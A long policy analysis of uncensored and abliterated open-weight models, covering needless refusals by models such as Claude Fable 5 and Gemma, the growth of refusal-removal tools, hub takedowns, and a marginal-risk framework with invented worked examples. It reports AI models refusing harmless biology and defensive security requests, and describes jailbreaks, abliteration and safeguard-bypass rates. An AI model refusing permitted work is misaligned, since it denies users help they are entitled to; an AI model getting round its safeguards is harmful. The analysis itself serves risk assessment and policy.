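Some of the most visible needless refusals in 2026 came from a closed model. At its June release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm found that the weaker model took over about 8% of the time on a broader mix of tasks.

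In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new filter had cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic said the filters for its next model, Fable 5.1, would still block some harmless requests.

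Hobbyists can't remove these refusals, because they don't have the weights and the filter is a separate program. But the refusals can lead people to use other models. The head of one company told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A biologist facing refusals could try an ordinary open model, or apply to Anthropic's programme for life-science professionals, which gives vetted users looser safeguards.

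### Security work with and without refusals

Defenders and attackers use much of the same vocabulary, so security is a likely area for needless refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a contest in which students protect computer systems from professional attackers. Counting vague answers as refusals, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack.

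Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others, perhaps because people who try to trick a model often claim to have permission. These models are now old, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a current one.

Li and colleagues compared the official Gemma model with an abliterated derivative. They asked both models to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs and worded each request in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as an authorised security review, and in the technical language of cyberattacks. This gave 177 attempts per model, and the researchers checked how far each repair got.

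| Stage reached | Official model | Abliterated model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable repair | 53 | 120 |
| Repair could be applied to the program | 44 | 115 |
| Repaired program compiled | 16 | 58 |
| Known attack no longer worked | 3 | 12 |
| Passed all the tests | 2 | 6 |

The abliterated model was far ahead in the early stages, but both models rarely produced a complete repair, and the difference in complete repairs, six against two, could easily be chance. The wording of the request explains much of the gap between the models. The official model gave 32 usable repairs when the request looked like an ordinary code review, but only 13 when it mentioned authorisation and 8 when it used the language of attacks.

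With the ordinary wording, the official model completed two repairs and the abliterated model completed one. The researchers repeated that version of the test with 71 flaws in Python programs and 65 in C and C++ programs. Across all the languages, the official model completed 15 of 195 repairs and the abliterated model completed 10. A defender who leaves out the security jargon may therefore lose nothing by using the official model. Leaving it out is harder in an automated system, which may pass on security reports full of jargon without anyone rewording them.

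The models also differed little in finding flaws. Both versions of Gemma answered nearly every question. The abliterated version's first guess at the faulty line was right 10.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the original. For a Qwen pair, the figures were 7.0% and 4.1%. The abliterated models showed signs of an advantage, but none of the models was accurate enough to rely on.

### Which benefits need an uncensored variant

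| Benefit | Did a derivative help? | Was there a substitute? | Does it need an uncensored variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or offline use | Yes, judging by downloads | Only if the developer publishes small copies | No |
| Mathematics, programming and translation | Yes, in tests | Often a better official model | No |
| Training moderation filters | Yes, by an unknown amount | Published examples, templates or a model altered in-house | No, but it can save time |
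| Simulating attackers | Claimed | Unknown | Possibly |
| Repairing insecure software | In tests, with some wordings | Plainer wording | Sometimes |
| Biology research | No evidence | Most original open models | Rarely |
| Adult fiction and role-play | Probably, judging by use | An original model, for much of it | For scenes the original refuses |

Adult fiction is probably the most common legitimate reason to want an uncensored variant, and also the least measured. Someone asking for a software repair can reword the request and get the same result, but taking the violence out of a murder scene changes the scene. However, people already use official models for much of their role-play.

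### Who should decide what a model may answer

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and his objection doesn't depend on these measurements. He compares AI models to search engines, since both process and retrieve information. On this view, people who are refused a lawful answer have lost something even if they could manage without the answer.

The biology results partly support Weidmann's concern. One company's model refused 91.5% of harmless requests and another's refused none, so whether researchers got help depended on company choices they had no say in. But the results also show that companies disagree about what to refuse, so a person turned away by one model can often try another. His concern would be more serious if all the major developers adopted the same restrictions.

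His comparison with a search engine fits factual questions better than some other uses. An adapter that produces sexual images of a particular woman doesn't retrieve information, and her interests count as well as the user's. His fear that only the powerful will have unrestricted models concerns capability as well as refusals. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, but most uncensored variants are far too small to match the best open models.

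Altering a model is also different from publishing it. Someone can believe that people should control the software on their own computers and still object to a public upload, because the upload also serves people who would never have altered a model themselves. Some of them want to write fiction and others want help with fraud or abuse, and the uploader can't choose which of them use the model.

As removing refusals gets easier, determined novelists and determined criminals both have less need for the public copy. Weidmann could reasonably answer that this freedom means little if only people with technical skill have it, and that a novelist shouldn't have to learn how models work to write a murder scene. But the convenience of the public copy also helps casual harassers, who might otherwise have given up.

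## What happened after new tools and removals

Sudden changes in supply help show how much the number of uncensored models on a hub matters. In late 2025 a new tool made such models much easier to produce, and hubs or uploaders have taken models down several times. None of these events was a controlled experiment, since other things were changing at the same time.

### A tool that automated abliteration

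Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of how language models operate internally. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 original models in November.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New uncensored originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
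| Total makers by the end of the period | about 640 | at least 1,055 |
| New makers per month | about 29 | about 92 |

(The last row follows from the one above it.)

The tool very probably caused most of this rise. The 132 models made with it were 55.5% of November's originals. About 106 were made in other ways, slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so the tool seems to have added to the older methods instead of replacing them. Its users also published more models each (4.6 on average) than users of other methods, and fewer of them stopped after one.

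By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals, or roughly 185 of the 338 a month. That is about three-quarters of the increase. The true share could be higher, because 10a Labs couldn't identify the method or specific tool behind 38% of all originals, or lower, because some of the tool's users would have altered models anyway.

The security company ThreatDown found a similar rise in a separate count, from 75 new models labelled as having no guardrails in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026 (*The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*). Both counts may exaggerate the growth somewhat, because models that disappeared before the researchers looked are missing from the earlier months, and uploads that carry the tool's name are easier to find by keyword.

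The hub's overall growth can't explain a near-quadrupling. Hugging Face was adding about 76,000 models a month in early 2026. If that rate had also quadrupled since 2025, the old rate would have been about 19,000 a month, and the hub would have taken more than ten years at that rate to reach its January size.

### Use grew on a different schedule

New GitHub applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared, so the tool can't have started the faster growth. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, whose registry was making such models easier to install.

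This is plausible, because a programmer needs only one model that works, and someone who already had one in mid-2025 gained little from the hundreds that followed. But the timing doesn't prove that Ollama was the cause. The original models were improving too, and AI assistants were making it quicker to write programs of every kind. Counting applications built on official models over the same months would help test the explanation. If those multiplied just as fast, the growth would have little to do with uncensored models. 10a Labs' data also end about four months after the tool's release, which may be too soon for programs built on its output to show up.

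Downloads seem to have risen a good deal since then. ThreatDown reported in mid-2026 that just over 6,000 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or similar had 22 million downloads in 30 days. Sokhansanj's larger set had 43.1 million downloads in total up to September 2025. Even if half of those came in the final six months, that would be only about 3.6 million a month.

The two lists differ, and automated traffic probably inflates both totals. Popular new original models such as Google's Gemma 4 also came out in between, and people might have wanted uncensored versions of them regardless of how those versions were made. Isolating the tool's effect would require monthly download counts from before and after its release, which nobody seems to have published. The 22 million downloads were still under 1% of the 2.8 billion in Friedman's snapshot of the hub from the same summer.

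### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face doesn't ban uncensored models as such. Its content policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, prohibits content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for either purpose.

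After pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face also began requiring uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. eSafety can act against the company if it fails to enforce the rule.

Enforcement has depended heavily on complaints. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face intervened against uncensored models only after users reported them. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* help page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That may deter a woman who has found an adapter made to depict her and doesn't want to draw attention to it.

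Uploaders can add Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" warning to their own models, and people can still download a model that carries it. Lin and colleagues, who found the warning on 16.5% of the models they studied, treat it as a sign that Hugging Face had found a violation. Their figure is therefore a poor measure of how many models the company acts against.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. In Anthropic's tests, the original version of that model had written working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, so it was far more capable than the typical uncensored variant. A month later, Stokel-Walker found other models by the same maker still on the hub, advertised as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", and models by other makers that were explicitly for attacks. Hugging Face didn't explain why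 it had removed only that one model. If the name was the reason, the maker could upload the same weights again under a blander one.

In 2025, after a reporter sent the company links to deepfake models, it also removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

A much larger set of models disappeared when the account of one of the leading repackagers vanished, after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had published 936 copies, or 11% of those in the firm's census. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. It reports that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but not how many of the 936 had an equivalent on another account. Some originals may have lost their only small copy, though anyone could make a new one while the original was still available. The case shows that copies are hard to eliminate,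 but not whether removing them reduces use, because nobody has measured whether downloads fell or moved to other accounts.

Models also survive on other sites, many of which import models from Hugging Face to enlarge their catalogues. A third of the models Lin and colleagues studied had spread to other platforms, though the share may be lower for hobbyist variants because their list includes popular base models.

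### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest removal so far took place on Civitai. The site tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and in May, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 models from before the ban and found that 33,804 (15%) were flagged as depicting a real person. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media, so the flags had probably missed many.

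Users had some warning and organised an archive, using software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found about 5,000 re-uploads there, roughly one in ten of the deleted models. The share that survived must be higher, since people also kept files on their own computers and shared them privately.

But the re-uploaded models were harder to find. Many had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't return them. Users had to know about a separate website that matched the deleted models to their new locations. This would hardly slow down a determined user, but it could stop someone who was only curious.

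Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied eight hubs and found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. About half of those dated April 2025 arrived on a single archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But every model they collected from the archive was a copy of one hosted elsewhere, so a bulk import by the archive's operators would explain the spike at least as well.

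The number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on likenesses of real people. Three-quarters of the models in the study concern sex or nudity in general, and only 935 (4%) imitate real people, so even a complete halt in new likenesses might barely have changed the monthly total. Civitai also announced the ban partway through May, so that month's count covers time both before and after the announcement.

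Those 935 models are the closest thing to a later count of likenesses. Civitai alone had 33,804 before the ban, so openly advertised likenesses seem to have become much rarer. But the comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues searched for a few keywords per category and would have missed models with names like "Test model".

Wang and colleagues report that 12% of their models remained available after a ban on their original platform. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual fine-tunes that 4chan users shared through one archive had been deleted from their original platform at least once. Neither figure is a survival rate, because both studies began with models that people could still get. To work out what share of deletions succeeded, the studies would also have had to count the banned models that had disappeared completely, which they could not do.

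Some of the sharing may have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that sharing of models and related tools on 4chan spiked briefly in July and August 2025, and interprets this as possible displacement from Civitai. The spike came about two months after the ban, which makes the link less certain. None of these studies measured the most important outcome, whether people made fewer sexual images of real women after the ban.

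### Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub

Hugging Face's policies may change under a new owner. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that both companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face was still independent at the time of the October removal.

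When he announced the agreement, Huang promised that the hub would remain open to models "from every model builder" and wouldn't require Nvidia hardware. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation but not uncensored models. The hub could accept every developer's models and still tighten or loosen its rules on what hobbyists do to them.

### Makers, repackagers and search listings

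A hub that wanted to reduce the use of uncensored variants could act at several points.

| Target | What action would reach | What would remain | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 22 accounts made 31% of originals, but most makers published only one | Copies on other accounts, and the tool for making more | Fewer variants for fiction and research |
| Repackagers | Three accounts made 52% of copies | The originals, which others can convert | Possible loss of many ordinary models |
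| Search listings | Any model with a recognisable label | Direct links, outside indexes and other registries | Models are harder to find but still available |

Acting against makers has become less promising since the tool's release, because new makers now appear about three times as fast. There are fewer repackagers to act against, but judging by 10a Labs' census, banning the one that converts models of all kinds would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one. Deleting only its uncensored copies would avoid this, but the hub would need a reliable way to identify them.

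Search listings are probably the best place to start. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) records that Hugging Face's policy already includes "unranking", but not how often the company uses it. Unranking would mainly affect casual users, and the hub could easily reverse a mistake. It would also make the models harder for researchers to count, since every census of them has relied on search. It would do little about applications that get their models from Ollama, where the choice of which models to list may matter more.

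Child abuse models and sexual adapters of real people are a different case, because they have few or no legitimate uses and each copy can harm the person it depicts. Deleting them is worthwhile even if some copies survive. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories uploaded by only 424 accounts, so the company could remove many of them at once. But it would have to look for duplicates, because two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files.

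Restrictions on text models do more harm when legitimate users have no substitute. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees obvious risks in distributing unrestricted models freely but accepts that they also help security professionals investigate flaws. It also reports that Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, wants a middle way that lets people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

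Hugging Face needed such help itself in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack logs because they couldn't distinguish the company's defenders from an attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Limits on uncensored variants wouldn't have prevented this, because the model was Z.ai's own release.

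## Estimating the marginal risk

The benefit of a hub hiding or deleting uncensored variants depends on what people would do without them. Nobody has measured this directly, so any estimate has to combine evidence about the models with assumptions about how users would behave.

### The framework and its critics

Most discussion of marginal risk follows *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani et al., 2024), which sets out six steps for assessing the risk of an open model. The analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

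A full assessment of phishing would cover whether the fraudster is a lone beginner or an organised group, how common phishing was before, and how much of it email filters stop. A filter that catches fraudulent emails whoever wrote them will also catch many written by an uncensored variant. A laboratory finding that the variant writes such emails is only part of the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of the studies incomplete. They add that these studies weren't necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

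NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines marginal risk more narrowly. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable AI models, and greater for future releases than for weights already in circulation. These conditions exclude most hobbyist variants. The agency's example of less capable models is those under 10 billion parameters, and the typical uncensored variant has about 8 billion. A variant of a model that is already public also adds little to what is in circulation, apart from convenience. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concludes that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights.

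Developers can use this reasoning to justify too much risk. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises attackers' chance of success by one percentage point. Each developer can accurately say that its own release added little, but together they have added ten points. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also said that researchers mostly test open models after release, so evidence that would have justified holding a model back may arrive too late to withdraw it.

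Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### A formula and a worked case

The harm that a variant adds is roughly

added harm = N × (pᵥ − pₐ) × S

where N is the number of people who would try to misuse it, pᵥ is their chance of success with the variant, pₐ is their chance with the best alternative open to them, and S is the severity of one success. The best alternative differs from person to person, so the calculation has to treat each group separately and add the results.

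Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people use a ready-made variant to attempt a fraud, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs a victim $1,000. If nobody had published the variant, 700 of these people would have altered the original model themselves and succeeded at the same rate. Another 200 would have used a different tool, such as a closed chatbot that they tricked into helping, and 8% of them would have succeeded. The last 100 would have given up.

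| Without the variant, they would | People | Successes with the variant | Successes without it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a model themselves | 700 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Use another tool | 200 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Give up | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 86 | 14 |

Only frauds by people who would otherwise have given up count in full toward the variant's marginal risk. Fraudsters used the variant in all 100 frauds, but it added only 14, or $14,000 of losses. An investigator who attributed all 100 to the variant would overestimate its effect about sevenfold.

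The result changes a great deal with the shares:

| Would-be misusers | Alter a model | Use another tool | Give up | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced criminals | 900 | 90 | 10 | about 3 |
| The case above | 700 | 200 | 100 | 14 |
| The same people, when closed chatbots refuse more reliably | 700 | 50 | 250 | 26 |
| Casual users | 100 | 300 | 600 | 66 |

In the third row, better safeguards on closed chatbots nearly double the variant's marginal risk, because fewer people have a good substitute for it. The total stays at 100 frauds as long as the variant is available, so the better safeguards don't reduce fraud by these people.

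The calculation leaves out some of the effect on the 700. They save time by downloading a finished variant, and some will use that time to try again. If each made 5% more attempts, the variant would add another three or four frauds.

### The choice of comparison

The estimated marginal risk from the same 1,000 people depends heavily on what the open release is compared with. Suppose without any open release, 700 of them would trick a closed model of similar ability into helping and 300 would give up. If nobody had released the model in any form, perhaps 400 would continue with older tools, with a 5% chance of success.

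| Compared with | Successes in that case | Added by the variant |
|---|---|---|
| A hub with dozens of similar variants | 100 | 0 |
| The original open model, with no ready-made variants | 86 | 14 |
| A closed model only | 56 | 44 |
| Older tools only | 20 | 80 |

In this example, open models can add a lot of risk even if one more upload adds none. Of the 44 frauds in the third row, 30 would have happened with the original model alone, so they result from the developer's decision to publish the weights. The hub can prevent at most the other 14, and only by removing nearly all the variants.

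The right comparison depends on who is making the decision. A developer choosing between an open and a closed release should use the figure of 44. A hub deciding whether to remove a whole class of variants should use the figure of 14. A moderator deciding whether to remove a single page may find that removing it changes nothing.

Closed models also vary in how well they resist misuse. The safety group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A would-be fraudster with access to such a model has a fairly good alternative to an uncensored variant, at least until the company fixes the flaw.

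### Originals that barely resist

If an original model already helps with harmful work, removing its refusals adds little risk. The best-studied example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web reported these results, citing TechCrunch.

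GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of CAISI's ten long tasks in building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. These results are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks resembled technical assignments more than declarations of criminal intent.

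On this evidence, GLM-5.2's refusals mainly stop people who announce that they want to do harm, which a competent attacker has no reason to do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model's help, in some cases with a very basic pretext. The safeguards on its successor, GLM-5.3, seem no harder to get around. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that didn't work on safeguarded Claude models.

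An uncensored variant spares hackers like these a few sentences of pretence. It helps more when a request is hard to disguise, such as a threat against a named person, or when the original model has stronger refusals. In Sokhansanj's laboratory test, modified models complied with four-fifths of harmful prompts, compared with about a fifth for the unmodified models.

A variant also helps more with long automated jobs. If a model refuses 5% of steps and the refusals are independent, it will finish only about 60% of ten-step jobs without interruption (0.95¹⁰). A person can reword a refused step, but an unattended program may stop.

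Nobody has measured how much risk an uncensored GLM-5.2 adds to that of the original in any of these situations. CAISI tested no altered copies, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The argument that variants add almost nothing because the original already complies is therefore convincing for skilled hacking, but it can't be extended to every harm. Even where it holds, it gives little reason to think open models as a whole are safe, because the risk then comes from the original release.

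### The argument from convenience

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that altering an open model takes little expertise or money. Many casual users still won't do it themselves, so a ready-made copy may add more risk than one would expect from how easy it is to make.

The download figures suggest that ready-made uncensored models reach many people who never make their own. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers of such models by March 2026, and ThreatDown later counted 22 million downloads in 30 days. Even if 99% of those downloads were automatic or repeated, the remaining 220,000 would outnumber the known makers by more than a hundred to one. Some downloaders could have altered a model themselves, and some people alter models without publishing them, so these figures don't show how many people depend on ready-made ones. Most downloaders presumably have no harmful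 purpose.

Criminals who expect to make money are probably harder to discourage than the average downloader. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A ransomware group could easily afford that, but it would stop most teenagers who wanted to harass a classmate. For the small models that run at home, the cost is already close to zero, so a ready-made fine-tune mainly saves the casual user time and the trouble of learning how to remove the safeguards.

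The convenience of a ready-made fine-tune matters less when the difficult part is running the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), so even a 4-bit copy would take up about 380 gigabytes. Someone who downloads a fine-tune still has to rent powerful machines and set them up.

A paid service that hosted the variant would remove both obstacles. Running a strong open model through a hosting service isn't expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the largest models, then, hosted services may matter more than the files on the hub.

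### Ability matters more than numbers

Once a hub has a few uncensored variants with a given ability, another one barely changes pᵥ − pₐ. A more capable original model, however, raises pᵥ for everyone who can run it. For example, a single variant of a model that can break into a browser might give many people that ability, even if the hub already has a thousand small variants that can't.

Open models have improved quickly at exploiting software flaws. ExploitBench, a public test, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and scores points for each stage it reaches on the way to running its own code.

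| Model | Weights | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | US government |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | US government |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | US government |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 77% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

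The government figures are all from CAISI, which published Kimi K3's later than the others. Z.ai's own figures are from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on Z.ai's test, slightly higher than on the government's, so Z.ai's figures may be slightly too high. That can't explain a rise from 24% to 54% within Z.ai's own testing.

These scores include partial progress, but an attacker needs a working exploit. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20. Two months later, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release, succeeded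 in 56. Vonk, who reports these counts, adds that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of a separate set of 100 tasks, on which GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

The 12% success rate shouldn't be used directly as pᵥ. Five independent attempts at 12% each would produce at least one success 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). But attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so a few easy flaws may account for most of the 50 successes. The flaws also have patches, so an exploit works only on people who haven't updated their browsers.

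The benchmark may understate what an expert can do with the model. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was a specialist, though, and a beginner might not have known what to have the model examine or what to do with the result.

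Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but other evidence supports its findings. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai was concerned enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks of safety testing, and that it acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified the model after release.

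Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model more capable, whereas removing refusals can't, since it teaches the model nothing. Z.ai used a large collection of simulated workplaces, some built by AI agents, which few hobbyists could match. If such training became cheap, hobbyists could add dangerous abilities as well as remove refusals, and comparisons based only on compliance would miss most of the change.

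Most uncensored variants are still far below this level, but their makers have begun to alter the strongest open models too, and those few variants matter disproportionately.

Part of the risk that an open release adds depends on how far it lags behind comparable closed models. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became public. Each flaw they also fixed in time lowers pᵥ for anyone who later tries to exploit it with an open model.

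### Estimates by type of harm

The estimates below are judgements based on the available evidence. They cover only the risk that hobbyist derivatives add. The original open models may carry a much larger risk.

| Harm | Added by hobbyist derivatives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Considerable | High that it is more than slight, low about the number of victims |
| Fraud | Slight for each fraudster, possibly large in total | Low |
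| Cyberattack | Small so far | Moderate |
| Biological attack | A very small rise in the chance of a very large harm | Low |

#### Sexual imagery

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. People could already fake such images in Photoshop, but it took skill. Once somebody publishes a model tuned to imitate a particular woman, people without that skill can make them too. Most of the model's users are probably closer to the casual users in the worked case than to the experienced criminals, so a large share would give up or get a worse result without the model.

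According to the paper, stopping the spread of the image models themselves is infeasible because many run on a phone or laptop, but action against the specially tailored versions is feasible and warranted. Since then, closed services such as Grok and tools that need only one photograph have given harassers better alternatives, so one more celebrity adapter adds less harm. These alternatives do much less to reduce the harm from adapters depicting known child victims, for which the recorded cases show no good substitute.

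#### Fraud

Nearly every uncensored variant can write a fake bank email, since even a small model is good enough. Most alternatives to these variants can too, because the email contains little that a real bank wouldn't write. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy special-purpose chatbots, jailbreaks or stolen accounts can now run GLM-5.2 and generate phishing emails and fraud scripts themselves. The model in his example is also a developer's own model rather than a hobbyist fine-tune.

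The total could still be large because so many people attempt fraud. If 100,000 fraudsters used variants and their chance of success rose by a tenth of a percentage point, there would be 100 more victims. Police would be unlikely to notice the difference. Nobody knows whether the true rise is a tenth of a point, a full point or zero, and email filters and bank checks would offset some of any increase.

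#### Cyberattack

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. That assumption is less secure now that open models trail closed ones by months. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but Axios doesn't say whether anyone had altered the agents' models.

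Hobbyists' variants probably account for little of the increase, because the strongest original models already help with exploit development when the user doesn't mention a crime. Attackers' limited skill also reduces the harm. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers have seen in real attacks isn't very good, and that attackers don't yet have the skill to use these models on as large a scale as they want.

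This estimate would change if Z.ai and its competitors trained their models to reliably refuse exploit work. Fewer attackers could then use the original models unmodified, so ready-made variants would add more risk. The variants would also be more useful to defenders, who can now usually get the same help from the originals, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

#### Biological attack

NTIA's main concern was that open models would lower the barrier for people without expertise. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker must also obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

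Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. By July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could not rule out biological and chemical risk for most of the models it assessed (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

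Removing refusals probably adds little risk for many models, since most of the open models in the protein-design test seldom refused. A derivative that added knowledge the original model lacked would be more worrying, especially if the original's developers had deliberately left that knowledge out.

Because the possible harm is so large, the formula is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack, a variant raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, and a success kills a million people. The variant then adds 1,000 expected deaths. If it raises the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it adds 10. No existing test can distinguish these cases. A trial could at least show whether the variant improves the planning stage. Similar groups of beginners would receive the variant, the original model or only a search engine, and experts would then judge their plans.
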